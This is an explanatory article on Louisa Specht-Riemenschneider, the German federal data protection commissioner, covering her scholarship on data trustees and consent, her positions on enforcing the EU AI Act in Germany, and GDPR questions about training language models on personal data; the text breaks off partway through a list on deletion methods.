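# Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider on AI, data protection and the enforcement of the EU AI Act

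## Who is Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, and what did she argue as a scholar?

Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider is a German legal scholar who served as Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) from September 2024 until the end of September 2026. She studied law in Bremen and took her doctorate in Freiburg, according to her official biography, BfDI's *Prof. Dr. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider*. In 2017, also in Freiburg, she completed her habilitation, the second and larger thesis that German universities traditionally expect of a future professor. By then she had already held a junior professorship in Cologne and taken a chair in Passau, according to her CV at the University of Bonn (2026). In April 2018 she took a chair in Bonn, where she also directed a centre for making medical data usable. Before becoming commissioner, she oversaw the setting up of the federal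 government's Data Institute.

Former politicians had often held the federal post, but Specht-Riemenschneider belonged to no party and was proposed by the liberal FDP and the Greens, as Rath (2026), in *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter*, wrote in the newspaper taz. Her term should have lasted five years, but on 17 March 2026 she announced her resignation for health reasons, staying on until parliament had found a successor. The Freiburg law professor Moritz Hennemann took over on 1 October, as Kulbatzki (2026), in *Neuer Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragter*, reported. He and Specht-Riemenschneider had together edited a commentary on the EU's Data Act and Data Governance Act, which deal with access to data and intermediaries for sharing them, and he had held her old chair in Passau from 2020 to 2023.

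### The two laws and the authorities behind them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a legal basis for processing personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. One such basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interests", under which a company weighs its own interest in the processing against the interests of the people concerned and may go ahead unless theirs outweigh its own. Fines for breaching the core rules can reach 20 million euros or, for a company, 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

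Specht-Riemenschneider never read data protection law as a general restriction on the use of data. She set out her view in a chapter written with Ruben Schneider, her personal adviser at the federal office, for *Datenrecht im Ausnahmefall* (2025), edited by von Lewinski, Schröder and Barczak. They point out that Article 1 of the GDPR protects the free movement of personal data as well as people's rights. They read the regulation as setting firm limits and permitting uses of data within them.

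The AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, regulates AI systems largely as products. It bans a few practices outright and applies heavier duties to high-risk systems, meaning those used in ways the Act treats as dangerous to safety or fundamental rights, such as in hiring or law enforcement. The same software can also come under the GDPR. A program that ranks job applicants has to meet the AI Act's requirements on matters such as documentation and human oversight, and the employer who runs it still needs a legal basis under the GDPR for using the applicants' data.

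Germany divides the supervision of data protection between the federation and the states. As Federal Commissioner, Specht-Riemenschneider supervised federal bodies and some sectors, such as telecommunications, but not most private developers of AI. The states' data protection authorities supervise most private companies and the states' own public bodies, so an AI start-up in Munich answers to a Bavarian authority. If a company has its European headquarters in another EU country, that country's authority takes the lead, which is why the Irish authority fined Meta 405 million euros in 2022 and TikTok 345 million in 2023.

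Germany's federal and state data protection authorities agree joint positions in the Data Protection Conference (DSK), but these are not binding. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities and can issue binding decisions; it has overruled the Irish authority several times. Under the AI Act, separate market surveillance authorities check AI systems and can order corrections or withdrawal. Germany's main market surveillance authority for AI, under a law of July 2026 called the KI-MIG, is the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms, energy and other networks. A Federal Commissioner could therefore advise, coordinate and argue about private-sector AI, but could seldom give orders.

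### Data as a good, technology as a rule

Her doctoral thesis, *Konsequenzen der Ökonomisierung informationeller Selbstbestimmung* (2011), dealt with the trade in personal data and its consequences for "informational self-determination", the German constitutional right to decide how one's own data are used. She argued that personal data had become an economic good and that private law had to treat them as one. She and Schneider remark in the volume by von Lewinski and colleagues that few lawyers took that view at the time. They also cite the thesis for the point that consumer law found remedies decades ago for people who are formally free to choose but not free in practice, and that data protection law still hardly reflects those remedies.

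This gap between formal and real choice recurs in her later work. In slides for a lecture in Mainz, Specht-Riemenschneider (2022) argued that consent creates markets for data and that these markets fail, a diagnosis she returned to in theses of 2025. In her account, users know less than the companies, need time to compare terms, and do not decide rationally. Data about one person can also reveal something about others who never agreed to anything. Two of her four remedies take the decision away from the individual: absolute bans on especially dangerous processing, and statutory permission for processing in the public interest, for instance through a data trustee.

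Part of the evidence for her scepticism about consent is a 2019 Eurobarometer survey that she and Schneider cite. Only 13 percent of respondents said they read privacy notices in full, while 47 percent read them in part and 37 percent not at all. The figures show that most people agree to things they have not read properly, but not whether they would refuse if they had. On that question, she and Schneider rely on behavioural research, which finds that people overrate an immediate benefit, such as a free newspaper article, and underrate a later drawback, such as advertising that influences them.

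Her habilitation, published in 2019 as *Diktat der Technik* ("The dictates of technology"), moved from data to technology in general. It starts with the e-book. A publisher who did not want readers to copy a book used to need a contract term, but a technical lock on the file makes that term unnecessary. Specht argues that technology displaces legal rules wherever one party can settle by design what the parties or the legislature would otherwise have settled. She asks what limits the law should set on such design and what becomes of freedom of contract. The problem is practical because a buyer may ignore an unfair clause once a court strikes it down, but a lock keeps working until somebody removes it.

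She also helped define "data law" as a field wider than privacy. The handbook by Specht-Riemenschneider, Werry and Werry, *Datenrecht in der Digitalisierung*, offers a first definition of the field and covers property rights in data, contracts for transferring data, competition law and the seizure of data by creditors. In an expert report for the federal research ministry, she and the economist Wolfgang Kerber examined rights in data, she from the perspective of comparative law and he from that of social science. She later drew on that report for the finding that, as a rule, nobody has an absolute right to data of the kind an owner has to a house. This finding matters for everything she wrote on trustees.

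### How a data trustee works

A data trustee is an intermediary that manages access to data on behalf of the people or firms concerned. Specht-Riemenschneider and Kerber (2022), in *Datentreuhänder*, compare it with other data intermediaries, which put suppliers and recipients in touch or pass data from one to the other. A trustee does much the same work, but a contract or statute obliges it to act in somebody else's interest and, in case of doubt, to put its own interests aside. It receives authority to decide who gets access and on what terms, but not ownership of the data, because data have no owner in the full sense.

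Patients' data are her most developed example. Hospitals hold scans and records that could help researchers to recognise rare diseases, but a patient's consent usually covers only the purposes that the form lists, and nobody can list a research question that has yet to come up. Without consent, researchers have to weigh interests, cannot be sure that a court would agree with the result, and often drop the project. Blankertz and Specht (2021), in *What regulation for data trusts should look like*, a paper for a Berlin think tank, proposed a different route:

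1. The legislature creates a legal basis for medical research, by universities and companies alike, with data that a trustee provides. It takes the place of broad consent forms. Patients keep the right to opt out, and ethics committees continue to review projects.
2. A body under state supervision certifies the trustee's IT security.
3. The law admits only institutions that do medical research and have no business in insurance or advertising. This applies to the trustee as well as to those who want the data.
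4. The trustee fits access to the project. Often the researchers need not receive any records: their algorithm goes to the places where the data are, learns there and brings back only what it has learned, a method known as federated learning. A study of common risk factors may need only aggregate figures. A search for unknown causes of a rare disease needs individual records, and for these the trustee replaces names with codes.

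She and Kerber later described a stricter variant, the "data clean room", in which several institutions combine their data in a protected environment that even they cannot look into. The data is analysed there only for research in the public interest, and only the results leave.

The exclusion of insurers shows how she dealt with conflicts of interest. Blankertz and Specht concede that an insurance group might well pursue useful medical research. They would still exclude it, because an insurer can use knowledge about illness to refuse customers or charge them more, and because they value patients' trust above the research that would be lost. Payment can also create a conflict, since a trustee paid by the volume of data has a reason to grant access too often. They also warn that a trustee may be so passive that the data go unused, a danger that critics of commercial trustees tend to overlook.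 A trustee may also favour its own sister companies, which does most harm when the trustee is powerful and its users cannot easily leave.

Blankertz and Specht argue that how strictly the law regulates a trustee should depend on the risk, an approach they compare with the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. They assess that risk by looking at where the data are stored and whether anyone has to use the trustee. Central storage allows more kinds of analysis, but it gives the trustee power over a large pool of data and makes a successful attack more damaging. Compulsory use also increases the risk, since nobody can avoid a badly designed trustee. It needs a special justification, such as a close link to health care or transport, or a market in which one side holds most of the bargaining power.

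Manufacturers have designed connected cars to send data to the manufacturers' own servers, and repair shops, insurers and accident researchers can get the data only if the manufacturer agrees. A statutory trustee could instead hold the data and open them to everyone on equal terms. Specht-Riemenschneider and Kerber found this idea attractive but wanted it worked out further, and recommended rules on fair access for the short run. By contrast, Blankertz and Specht saw no need for restrictive rules, and suggested incentives instead, for farm data and for "product passports", which record what a product consists of so that others can recycle it.

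### The dispute over neutrality

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) wanted a simpler rule. In *Neue Datenintermediäre* (2020), it demanded a legal framework requiring trustees to be independent and neutral, with no economic interest of their own in exploiting the data. The reasoning is that a trustee profiting from data will sooner or later put its profit first. The draft Data Governance Act similarly required a separate legal entity for data-sharing services and barred them from using the data for their own purposes.

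Blankertz and Specht replied that somebody has to pay for a trustee, and that private founders have no reason to set one up if it may pursue no interest of its own. That would leave the state as the only provider, which they doubted was wise given how slowly German public bodies had digitised. Each additional duty would also put trustees at a disadvantage against companies that exchange data directly. A general ban on ties to other business would affect useful models too. For example, the Dutch chocolate maker Tony's Chocolonely built a platform for tracing its own cocoa and then opened it to competitors. Blankertz and Specht preferred rules against particular conflicts, such as the ban on insurers, disclosure of a trustee's sources of income, or separate consent before a trustee makes money from personal data.

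The argument about incentives is sound, but its examples of harmless integration, such as the one about cocoa beans, come mostly from industry, where a conflict of interest costs a business partner money and does not expose anyone's illnesses. For private individuals, Specht-Riemenschneider moved somewhat closer to the consumer advocates' position. Her view changed on personal information management systems (PIMS), services that grant or refuse consent to data processing on a user's behalf. In July 2021, she and Blankertz would have let a PIMS make money from personal data if users expressly agreed. Seven months later, she and Kerber wanted to let it sell only services, not data, and to forbid it to take payment from companies that want the data. Users would pay, with subsidies so that protection does not depend on income.

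Practical experience with data trustees was still inconclusive when she wrote. Deutsche Telekom was to act as trustee for Microsoft's German cloud, but that project ended in 2019. Personal information management systems (PIMS) existed, but consumers hardly used them. Specht-Riemenschneider and Kerber argued that this was because websites were free to ignore the instructions sent through a PIMS, which made the systems of little use. They therefore wanted the legislature to require companies to follow these instructions, and to set common technical standards, before it refined the rules on risk. They added that trustees almost never solve a problem alone.

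### Access to data for research

The medical example is part of a broader claim that Germany has two opposite problems with data. Companies use too much personal data online, some of it illegally, while researchers in health care use too little. The GDPR already treats research more favourably than other purposes, so it is not the obstacle in principle. According to Specht-Riemenschneider and Kerber, hospitals and universities are deterred because they can't be sure how a weighing of interests will turn out.

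Statutory permission would remove that uncertainty, and German law already had a small-scale model. Under the Transplant Act, researchers can obtain data from the transplant register without consent if seeking consent would take disproportionate effort, the public interest in the research outweighs the patient's interest, and the research aim cannot be reached otherwise. A separate office first replaces the names with codes. Blankertz and Specht wanted to extend elements of this model to other fields, starting where research is urgent and data exist. They pointed to Britain, where specialised health data hubs had made 157 data sets available and carried out 300 projects within a year and a half.

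Permission alone does not make anyone hand over data, so they considered requiring publicly funded research, and perhaps later hospitals, to contribute it. They also considered a reciprocity rule under which anyone who wants other people's data must supply some too. She and Kerber also proposed a coordinating office to help researchers find out what the many existing registers contain. They wrote that opening electronic patient records further to research deserves "unqualified support", as long as the data protection rules are upheld at every stage.

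The drawback is that an opt-out changes the default, so the scheme includes data from patients who never hear of it. Blankertz and Specht acknowledge that researchers or outsiders may recognise individuals in a data set, and that people who fear this may avoid treatment. Large technology companies with health businesses could gain most from the sharing. Certification and coded records reduce these risks but do not remove them, and the case for the scheme depends on Blankertz and Specht's judgement that better diagnosis and treatment justify the remaining risk.

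Specht-Riemenschneider thinks parliament should make that judgement. She and Schneider called for a political debate, "finally", about which purposes deserve privileges. She had made a similar argument when she took office, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner wants to focus on AI, security and health*. She named health first among her three priorities and said legislators should make clear which processing society wants. She thought it unfair to leave the whole responsibility to the people whose data is processed and those who process it.

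### Consumer protection and scoring

She was deputy chair of the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV) from 1 December 2018, according to her earlier CV, University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider* (2021). The council advises the ministry responsible for consumer protection. FAU, the university of her fellow member Veronika Grimm, said at the time that the council dated from November 2014 and had nine members from different disciplines.

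The council's previous members wrote its report on scoring, *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring*, which appeared in the autumn of 2018, shortly before she joined. Scoring means giving a person a number that predicts behaviour, such as the likelihood of repaying a loan or causing a car accident. A bank or an insurer uses the number to decide whether to offer a contract and at what price. The council wanted providers to explain clearly to consumers which main characteristics go into a score and, where possible, how much each one counts. The GDPR separately restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit.

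Her own proposals on transparency concern the form of information more than its amount. In their chapter in the volume by von Lewinski and colleagues, she and Schneider observe that the GDPR's duties to inform can leave people uninformed, because people faced with pages of text take in nothing. They suggest one-page summaries, standard symbols and software that prepares the information for the user. For consent, they propose set wording and the kind of judicial review that German law applies to standard contract terms, a more concrete version of the remedy in her doctoral thesis. Where consent cannot work because one side is too weak or the data concern third parties, they want the legislature to replace it with clear permissions and prohibitions.

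She and Schneider also defend the GDPR's combination of public supervision and private claims for damages. They argue that there is too much daily data processing for authorities to follow up, and that people who stand to receive compensation have a reason to sue. On taking office, she was less optimistic about how this works in practice, saying that private individuals could enforce their rights against large internet companies only at great expense.

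## What role did she want for data protection authorities under the AI Act?

The AI Act had been in force for a month when Specht-Riemenschneider became Federal Commissioner, and Germany had not yet decided who would enforce it. The German data protection authorities had already asked for that role. After the government chose the Federal Network Agency instead, she asked parliament for a binding say on data protection questions rather than control of AI supervision.

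### What the AI Act gives data protection authorities

The AI Act does not change the GDPR or the powers that data protection authorities have under it. If an AI system processes personal data, a data protection authority can investigate and, if necessary, forbid the processing, regardless of the market surveillance authority's view of the system as a product. Articles 77 and 74(8) of the AI Act add to these powers.

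Article 77 allows authorities that protect fundamental rights, including data protection authorities, to demand documents they need for their work. This covers the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. If the documents are not enough to establish whether fundamental rights have been violated, the authorities may ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. An authority investigating a hiring program could, for example, find out how it ranks invented applicants who differ only in age. Specht-Riemenschneider counted such tests among her office's new powers in her annual report for 2025, BfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026).

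Article 74(8) goes further, because it can turn a data protection authority into a market surveillance authority. It covers high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes such as elections, together with biometric systems that serve these purposes. For all of them, a member state must designate either

- the data protection authorities that are competent under the GDPR or under Directive 2016/680, which contains the EU's data protection rules for police and criminal justice, or
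- another authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of that directive.

Those conditions amount to complete independence. The authority takes no instructions and has its own staff and budget, and its members need relevant qualifications, particularly in data protection. Much of the German dispute was about whether a body inside the Federal Network Agency could meet those conditions.

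### The authorities' bid

In May 2024, months before Specht-Riemenschneider took office, the DSK recommended the federal and state data protection authorities as market surveillance authorities for AI in general. According to heise's *Germany's data protection authorities also want to enforce the AI Act*, the DSK argued that they were already intended for this role under the Act in areas such as policing and elections, and that they had long experience with complaints and European cooperation. Companies would get "advice and supervision from a single source". The recommendation did not cover cars, finance or critical infrastructure.

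Experts at a Bundestag hearing that month leaned towards the Federal Network Agency, as heise's *AI regulation* reported. Robert Kilian of the German AI Association expected it to supervise companies equally closely everywhere. Lajla Fetic, an expert on regulation, thought both the agency and the DSK were generally suitable, but had doubts about data protection authorities because the Act is mainly a product safety law. She could imagine them examining particular uses of AI, such as in the courts. Researchers from the University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer also recommended the agency, in a study for the Bertelsmann Foundation.

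The coalition government wanted to give most of the work to the agency, and the next government went further. A 2025 draft from its digital ministry also gave the agency supervision of the sensitive uses in Article 74(8), and planned a new independent chamber for them. The state data protection authorities protested on 4 September 2025 in a press release, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden*. Meike Kamp, the Berlin commissioner, said that EU law had already assigned this task to data protection authorities and left the German legislature no choice. By then the state authorities no longer claimed all AI supervision for themselves, and wrote that neither they nor the agency needed to have all of it.

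Specht-Riemenschneider took no part in the protest. Her spokesperson had no immediate answer when heise asked why, according to its report from the same week, *AI regulation*. Her absence does not prove that she disagreed, since the press release was issued only on behalf of the states.

Five weeks later, on 10 October, the DSK published its own opinion, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). The DSK demanded the role in Article 74(8) for the federal and state data protection authorities. It also wanted their decisions on data protection questions to be final and binding on the Federal Network Agency. As Federal Commissioner, Specht-Riemenschneider was a member of the DSK, so the opinion was also issued in her office's name. The opinion does not record votes or individual members' positions, so it is not evidence that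 she personally backed every demand.

The DSK argued more carefully than Kamp had, calling the role an option that the ministry had wrongly passed up. It read the Act as allowing "another authority" to accommodate countries where a separate independent body already supervises the police's use of data. It relied on recital 159, an explanatory passage of the Act that mentions powers the market surveillance authorities have received under the police directive. The recital does support this reading, but Article 74(8) only sets conditions for the other authority and does not require that it already exist. Germany could therefore choose a different body as long as it was independent enough.

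The DSK had a stronger case on federalism. Under the ministry's draft, the agency would also have supervised AI in state police forces and schools, although the constitution leaves policing and schools to the states. The government dropped this provision before the bill reached parliament. The states now designate the authorities that supervise AI in their own public bodies, and they can choose their data protection authorities for this role.

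### The Federal Network Agency and its special chamber

In its bill of March 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, the government argued that if several authorities shared the work, companies and public bodies would not know whom to turn to. The authorities might also interpret the Act differently, and they would compete for scarce AI specialists. The government added that data protection authorities focus primarily on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation. The German Startup Association had made a similar complaint in September 2025, when its chairwoman Verena Pausder spoke of a "federal confusion of competencies".

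The shortage of specialists is a real constraint. The government planned 43 posts for the agency's new tasks and expected to need outside experts too. The argument about a single contact point is weaker, because the KI-MIG divides supervision among many authorities anyway. BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises AI in banking and insurance, and existing product authorities cover AI in medical devices. The agency coordinates these authorities and forwards complaints to them. It could have done the same for data protection authorities.

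The special chamber drew more criticism than the agency. Its three members, the agency's president and two vice-presidents, decide by majority. The law forbids them to take instructions, and agency staff who work for the chamber answer only to its members. Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, still considered the chamber much less independent than a data protection authority. Sombetzki (2026) pointed out in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* that the government has the final say on who leads the agency. The Bundestag elects the Federal Commissioner, who also has a separate budget.

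Sombetzki also doubted the chamber's expertise, since one of the vice-presidents was responsible only for energy. This objection is better because the police directive allows governments to appoint the members of an independent authority but also calls for members who know data protection. German law requires the head of the agency's office for digital services to have expertise, but the KI-MIG has no comparable requirement for the chamber.

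The chamber also duplicates supervision, as the DSK had complained. If the Federal Police were to use facial recognition, the chamber would examine the system under the AI Act while the Federal Commissioner examined the data processing. If the Federal Commissioner had been put in charge of both, the police would have dealt with one authority instead of two. But two federal authorities would then have interpreted the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which the government wanted to avoid.

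### What she asked the Bundestag for

Specht-Riemenschneider set out her own position on 20 March 2026, three days after announcing her resignation, in a written statement for the Bundestag's digital committee, BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026). She described the plan to give the agency oversight of the sensitive uses but did not ask for that role herself. She criticised the bill for containing so little on cooperation between the agency and data protection authorities.

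She did object to the sentence about the authorities' lack of experience with product regulation, which she called a problematic generalisation. She replied that the AI Act takes the very high independence of data protection supervision as its standard for especially sensitive uses. She also rejected the idea that fundamental rights conflict with innovation, because the Act uses the same duties to protect those rights and to create equal conditions for companies. This was a fair answer to the government's view of fundamental rights. She was less convincing on product regulation, since she named no case in which a data protection authority had regulated a product.

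She based her legal argument on a judgment about Meta. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had prohibited the company from combining Facebook users' data with data from other services and websites without their consent, and had examined the GDPR to reach that decision. In July 2023, in case C-252/21, the EU Court of Justice held that a competition authority may examine the GDPR but must cooperate loyally with the data protection authorities. If they have already ruled on the same conduct, the competition authority may not depart from their decision. If it is in doubt, or they are still investigating, it must consult them and, where necessary, wait. Specht-Riemenschneider applied this duty to market surveillance authorities, which also encounter data protection questions while enforcing a different law.

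That seems right, because the Court derived the duty from a general principle of the EU treaties, not from competition law. But the judgment does not give data protection authorities a veto. If they raise no objection, or fail to reply within a reasonable time, the other authority may continue its investigation. The Court also did not prescribe a procedure for AI supervision, and she wanted the Bundestag to fill this gap.

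Her proposal was about Articles 79 and 82 of the AI Act. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority investigates a system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and orders the provider to correct or withdraw it if it breaks the Act. Article 82 lets the authority require measures against the risk from a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

For routine cases, Specht-Riemenschneider wanted data protection authorities to write guidelines and keep them up to date. Market surveillance authorities would have to follow these guidelines but could settle the data protection questions themselves, which would save time. If a case was too complex for the guidelines, the market surveillance authority would have to obtain an assessment from the competent data protection authority and take account of it in the rest of the procedure. Both authorities' lessons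 from such cases would go into the next version of the guidelines.

She asked for less than the DSK, which wanted a final decision that bound the Federal Network Agency on every data protection question. In complex cases, she asked only that the agency take the assessment into account. The guidelines she proposed would have been binding, but she did not explain who would write them. Germany has 17 state data protection authorities besides the federal one, and DSK positions are not binding, so the authorities would have needed a way to bind each other before they could bind the agency.

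### Sensitive data and the Digital Omnibus

She also wanted the law to settle who interprets Article 10(5). It allows providers of high-risk systems to process especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For instance, a provider can hardly tell whether its program puts disabled applicants at a disadvantage if it does not know which applicants are disabled. The provider may use such data only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

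In her statement, Specht-Riemenschneider treated Article 10(5) of the AI Act as a data protection rule, and therefore as a matter for data protection authorities to interpret. She cited a joint opinion of the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, in support of this view. The bill already contained a similar clarification for Article 59, which deals with the reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, and she asked for the same for Article 10(5).

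The question became more important in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed, in the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, to replace Article 10(5) with a broader permission that would also cover other AI systems and the organisations that use them. More companies could then rely on it, and more authorities would have to interpret it. The Commission also proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They would instead apply by December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

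Specht-Riemenschneider supported parts of the Omnibus, including its aim of making EU digital laws fit together better. In the interview that opens her annual report, she complained that neither the data proposal nor the AI proposal dealt with the weaknesses of consent that she had described as a scholar, such as unequal power and information overload.

### An illustration: a hiring program

An invented case shows how her procedure would have worked. A company in Hamburg sells a program that ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant complains to the Federal Network Agency that the program marks down people with gaps in their CVs, many of whom have been ill. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems already apply, and the agency opens an investigation under Article 79.

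1. The agency checks the technical documentation and whether a human can overrule the ranking. These are requirements of the AI Act, and it needs no help with them.
2. It discovers that the company used health data to test the program for bias. The guidelines tell it what to ask: whether artificial data would have been enough, who had access, and whether the company has deleted the data. If the answers are clear, the agency can finish the case alone.
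3. The company turns out to have received the data from employers who had collected them for sick pay, and it wants to use them again to correct the ranking. The guidelines do not cover this. The agency has to ask the Hamburg data protection authority for an assessment and take account of it before ordering a correction.

If the agency skipped the last step, it might order the company to correct the bias with data that the Hamburg authority then forbids it to use. Specht-Riemenschneider's office would have had no part in this case, because the company answers to the Hamburg authority. Much of the influence she was asking for would have gone to the state authorities.

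### What the KI-MIG adopted

The KI-MIG dates from 22 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline for designating the authorities. *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), as published in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, contains little of what she had asked for.

| Her request | The KI-MIG as enacted |
|---|---|
| Binding guidelines from data protection authorities for routine cases | No such guidelines |
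| Mandatory involvement in complex cases, with a duty to take account of the assessment | Market surveillance authorities must involve data protection authorities where a case affects their remit (section 9(4)), but the law sets no procedure and does not regulate what follows from their assessment |
| More precise rules on cooperation under Articles 79 and 82 | Authorities must tell each other in advance about planned measures where a case affects their remits (section 9(2)); the section names Article 79 but not Article 82 |
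| Clear competence over Article 10(5) | No mention of Article 10(5); data protection authorities assess only the requirements of Article 59, in the agency's sandbox (section 13(2)) |

The law requires data protection authorities to be involved, but this duty was already in the bill, and she had found it too vague. The legislature was more specific about cybersecurity. Section 10(2) requires the Federal Network Agency to draw up joint rules with the authority responsible for the cybersecurity of digital products on how to check high-risk systems. Parliament could have written a similar provision for data protection.

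Some of her ideas may still be put into practice informally. In the explanatory part of its bill, the government expected the agency and the Federal Commissioner to write joint guidelines and discuss complex cases together, and it estimated that the Federal Commissioner would need 4.6 additional posts for this. But the law does not make these guidelines binding. If the two authorities disagree about Article 10(5), the KI-MIG does not specify whose view prevails, so they must rely on the duty of loyal cooperation from the Meta judgment until a court decides.

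The government has until the end of January 2028, 18 months after the law's entry into force, to review how the authorities work together. Section 19 requires it to involve the data protection authorities in the review.

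## When may AI models be trained on personal data, and how should the GDPR change?

A developer needs a legal basis under the GDPR for any personal data in its training material, whichever authority supervises the AI system. This requirement is hard to meet for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers train them mostly on text copied from the web. Meta used 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for a version of its Llama 3 model. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), two of Specht-Riemenschneider's staff, cite this figure in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* to explain why it is so hard to remove all personal data before training. Copying, storing and sorting the text all count as processing, even if the page it came from is public.

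### Scraped text and the three-step test

Suppose a woman writes in a public forum, under her own name, that her brother has depression. A developer's program copies, or "scrapes", the page along with millions of others. To rely on consent, the developer would have to find and ask both the woman and her brother. It knows neither of them, and the brother may not know that the post exists. Either could also withdraw consent after the developer has trained the model.

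Private developers therefore often rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB explained what this requires in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. A developer has to pass three steps:

1. It names an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real. Building a chatbot that assists users can qualify, so this step is rarely the obstacle.
2. It shows that it needs the personal data for this purpose. If it could build the model just as well with less personal data, or with none, it fails here.
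3. It weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. Much depends on what they could reasonably expect. A politician who publishes a speech has to expect a wide audience, but someone posting in a small forum may not. Safeguards can tip the balance in the developer's favour.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, applies the test to scraping. The board suggests that developers first consider artificial data, define precisely what they collect, and leave out websites that clearly object to scraping. Developers may not have to inform people individually if that would take disproportionate effort. This exception is realistic, but it means the brother will probably never learn of the scraping he could object to.

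His depression causes a further difficulty. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing especially sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions, unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, which might include the woman's own illness but not her brother's. Article 10(5) of the AI Act does not help either, because it only concerns correcting bias. A developer can filter out obvious cases, but no filter catches every sentence that reveals an illness. The EDPB left this problem out of its opinion.

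The EDPB concluded in the opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them by accident through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Otherwise, the GDPR also applies to the model itself, and a company that uses somebody else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

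### Her case for specific legal bases

In the BfDI's annual report for 2025, Specht-Riemenschneider wrote that existing legal bases are often not designed for the way AI systems work. She called on the legislature to create specific ones. She saw it as the authorities' job to give guidance until then by interpreting existing law.

She gave the reason in the interview at the front of the report. Data protection law is fifty years old, and its principles of transparency, purpose limitation and accountability are based on a very different kind of processing. For example, a shop that collects an address to deliver a parcel can state the purpose exactly, but the developer of a general language model cannot list everything its users will do with it. She called the trade-off between the opportunities of AI and these principles the great question of our time, and warned against treating a useful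 technology as disreputable in itself.

Her argument is strongest for sensitive data, where the GDPR has no exception that fits scraping. For ordinary personal data, a developer can get an answer from the three-step test, but cannot be sure that an authority or a court will agree with how it weighed the interests. Medical researchers, in her earlier account, often dropped projects because of the same uncertainty, while AI developers went ahead and scraped the web.

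### Memorisation and the 2025 consultation

An AI model memorises training data when it retains them in a form that lets it reproduce them. Specht-Riemenschneider's office defined memorisation broadly to include reproducing the substance of the data as well as the exact words. To train a model, a developer splits the text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. The training program then adjusts these numbers, and many others in the network, until the model predicts text well. The trained model contains no readable entry for the woman or her brother, but researchers have extracted training data from language models, including commercial ones, in experiments that Bortnikov and Gosten cite.

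To find out how practitioners dealt with this, the office held a public consultation from 10 July to 31 August 2025. In the press release announcing it, Specht-Riemenschneider said she wanted to avoid "unrealistic and unclear regulations" and relied on providers and researchers for help (BfDI, 2025). The office asked seven questions, evaluated 30 written responses and held a round table. More than half of the responses came from business, including 36 percent from associations, and 7 percent came from civil society groups.

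One sixth of the respondents held that language models are never anonymous, and one sixth that they always are. The other two thirds wanted to assess the risk in each case. One association argued that the risk can be minimal if only a small group inside an organisation has access to the model.

The view that models do not store personal data suits the AI industry, because people could then not demand access to a model's contents or their deletion. An association similarly argued that people's rights apply to training, input and output but not to the mere existence of a model. A public body also supported the industry's view, calling a language model an abstract mathematical object and therefore always anonymous.

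A model contains no readable names, but it can still hold personal data, just as a compressed file does if someone can unpack it. Under the GDPR, data is personal if anyone could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use, and successful extraction shows that this is sometimes possible. Even if a trained model held no personal data, developers would still need a legal basis for collecting the text and training on it.

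Respondents also disagreed about how easily outsiders can extract personal data:

| View of the extraction risk | Share |
|---|---|
| Real or high | 37% |
| Low | 27% |
| Reduced by safeguards such as access controls | 16% |
| Varies from case to case | 11% |
| No personal data extracted, because the model newly generates what it puts out | 9% |

Some of those who considered the risk low argued that models output personal data only about public figures, and that public figures have different expectations of privacy. This argument does not apply to a private person whose name appears many times in the training data for some unfortunate reason.

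All these figures reflect the opinions of people and organisations that chose to respond, and do not measure how often models reveal personal data. A consultation with more civil society groups might have produced different shares. The number of answers also seems to have varied by question. On people's rights, for example, 76 percent favoured measures in the system around the model, which matches 19 of 25 answers but no whole number out of 30.

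### Why deletion is hard

The GDPR gives people the right to have their data deleted in certain cases, for instance if a company processed it unlawfully. A company can delete the brother's record from a database, but a language model has no such record. What it has learned about him is spread across numbers that it also uses to predict other text, and nobody can reliably tell which ones to change. Asking the model is not a reliable way to check what it has memorised, because language models invent facts. An answer that he has depression may come from the memorised post or from a guess.

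Bortnikov and Gosten set out where a developer could intervene:

- In the training data. The developer deletes the post and trains the model again from the start. This is the only method that really removes the data, but respondents considered it too expensive to repeat for individual requests.
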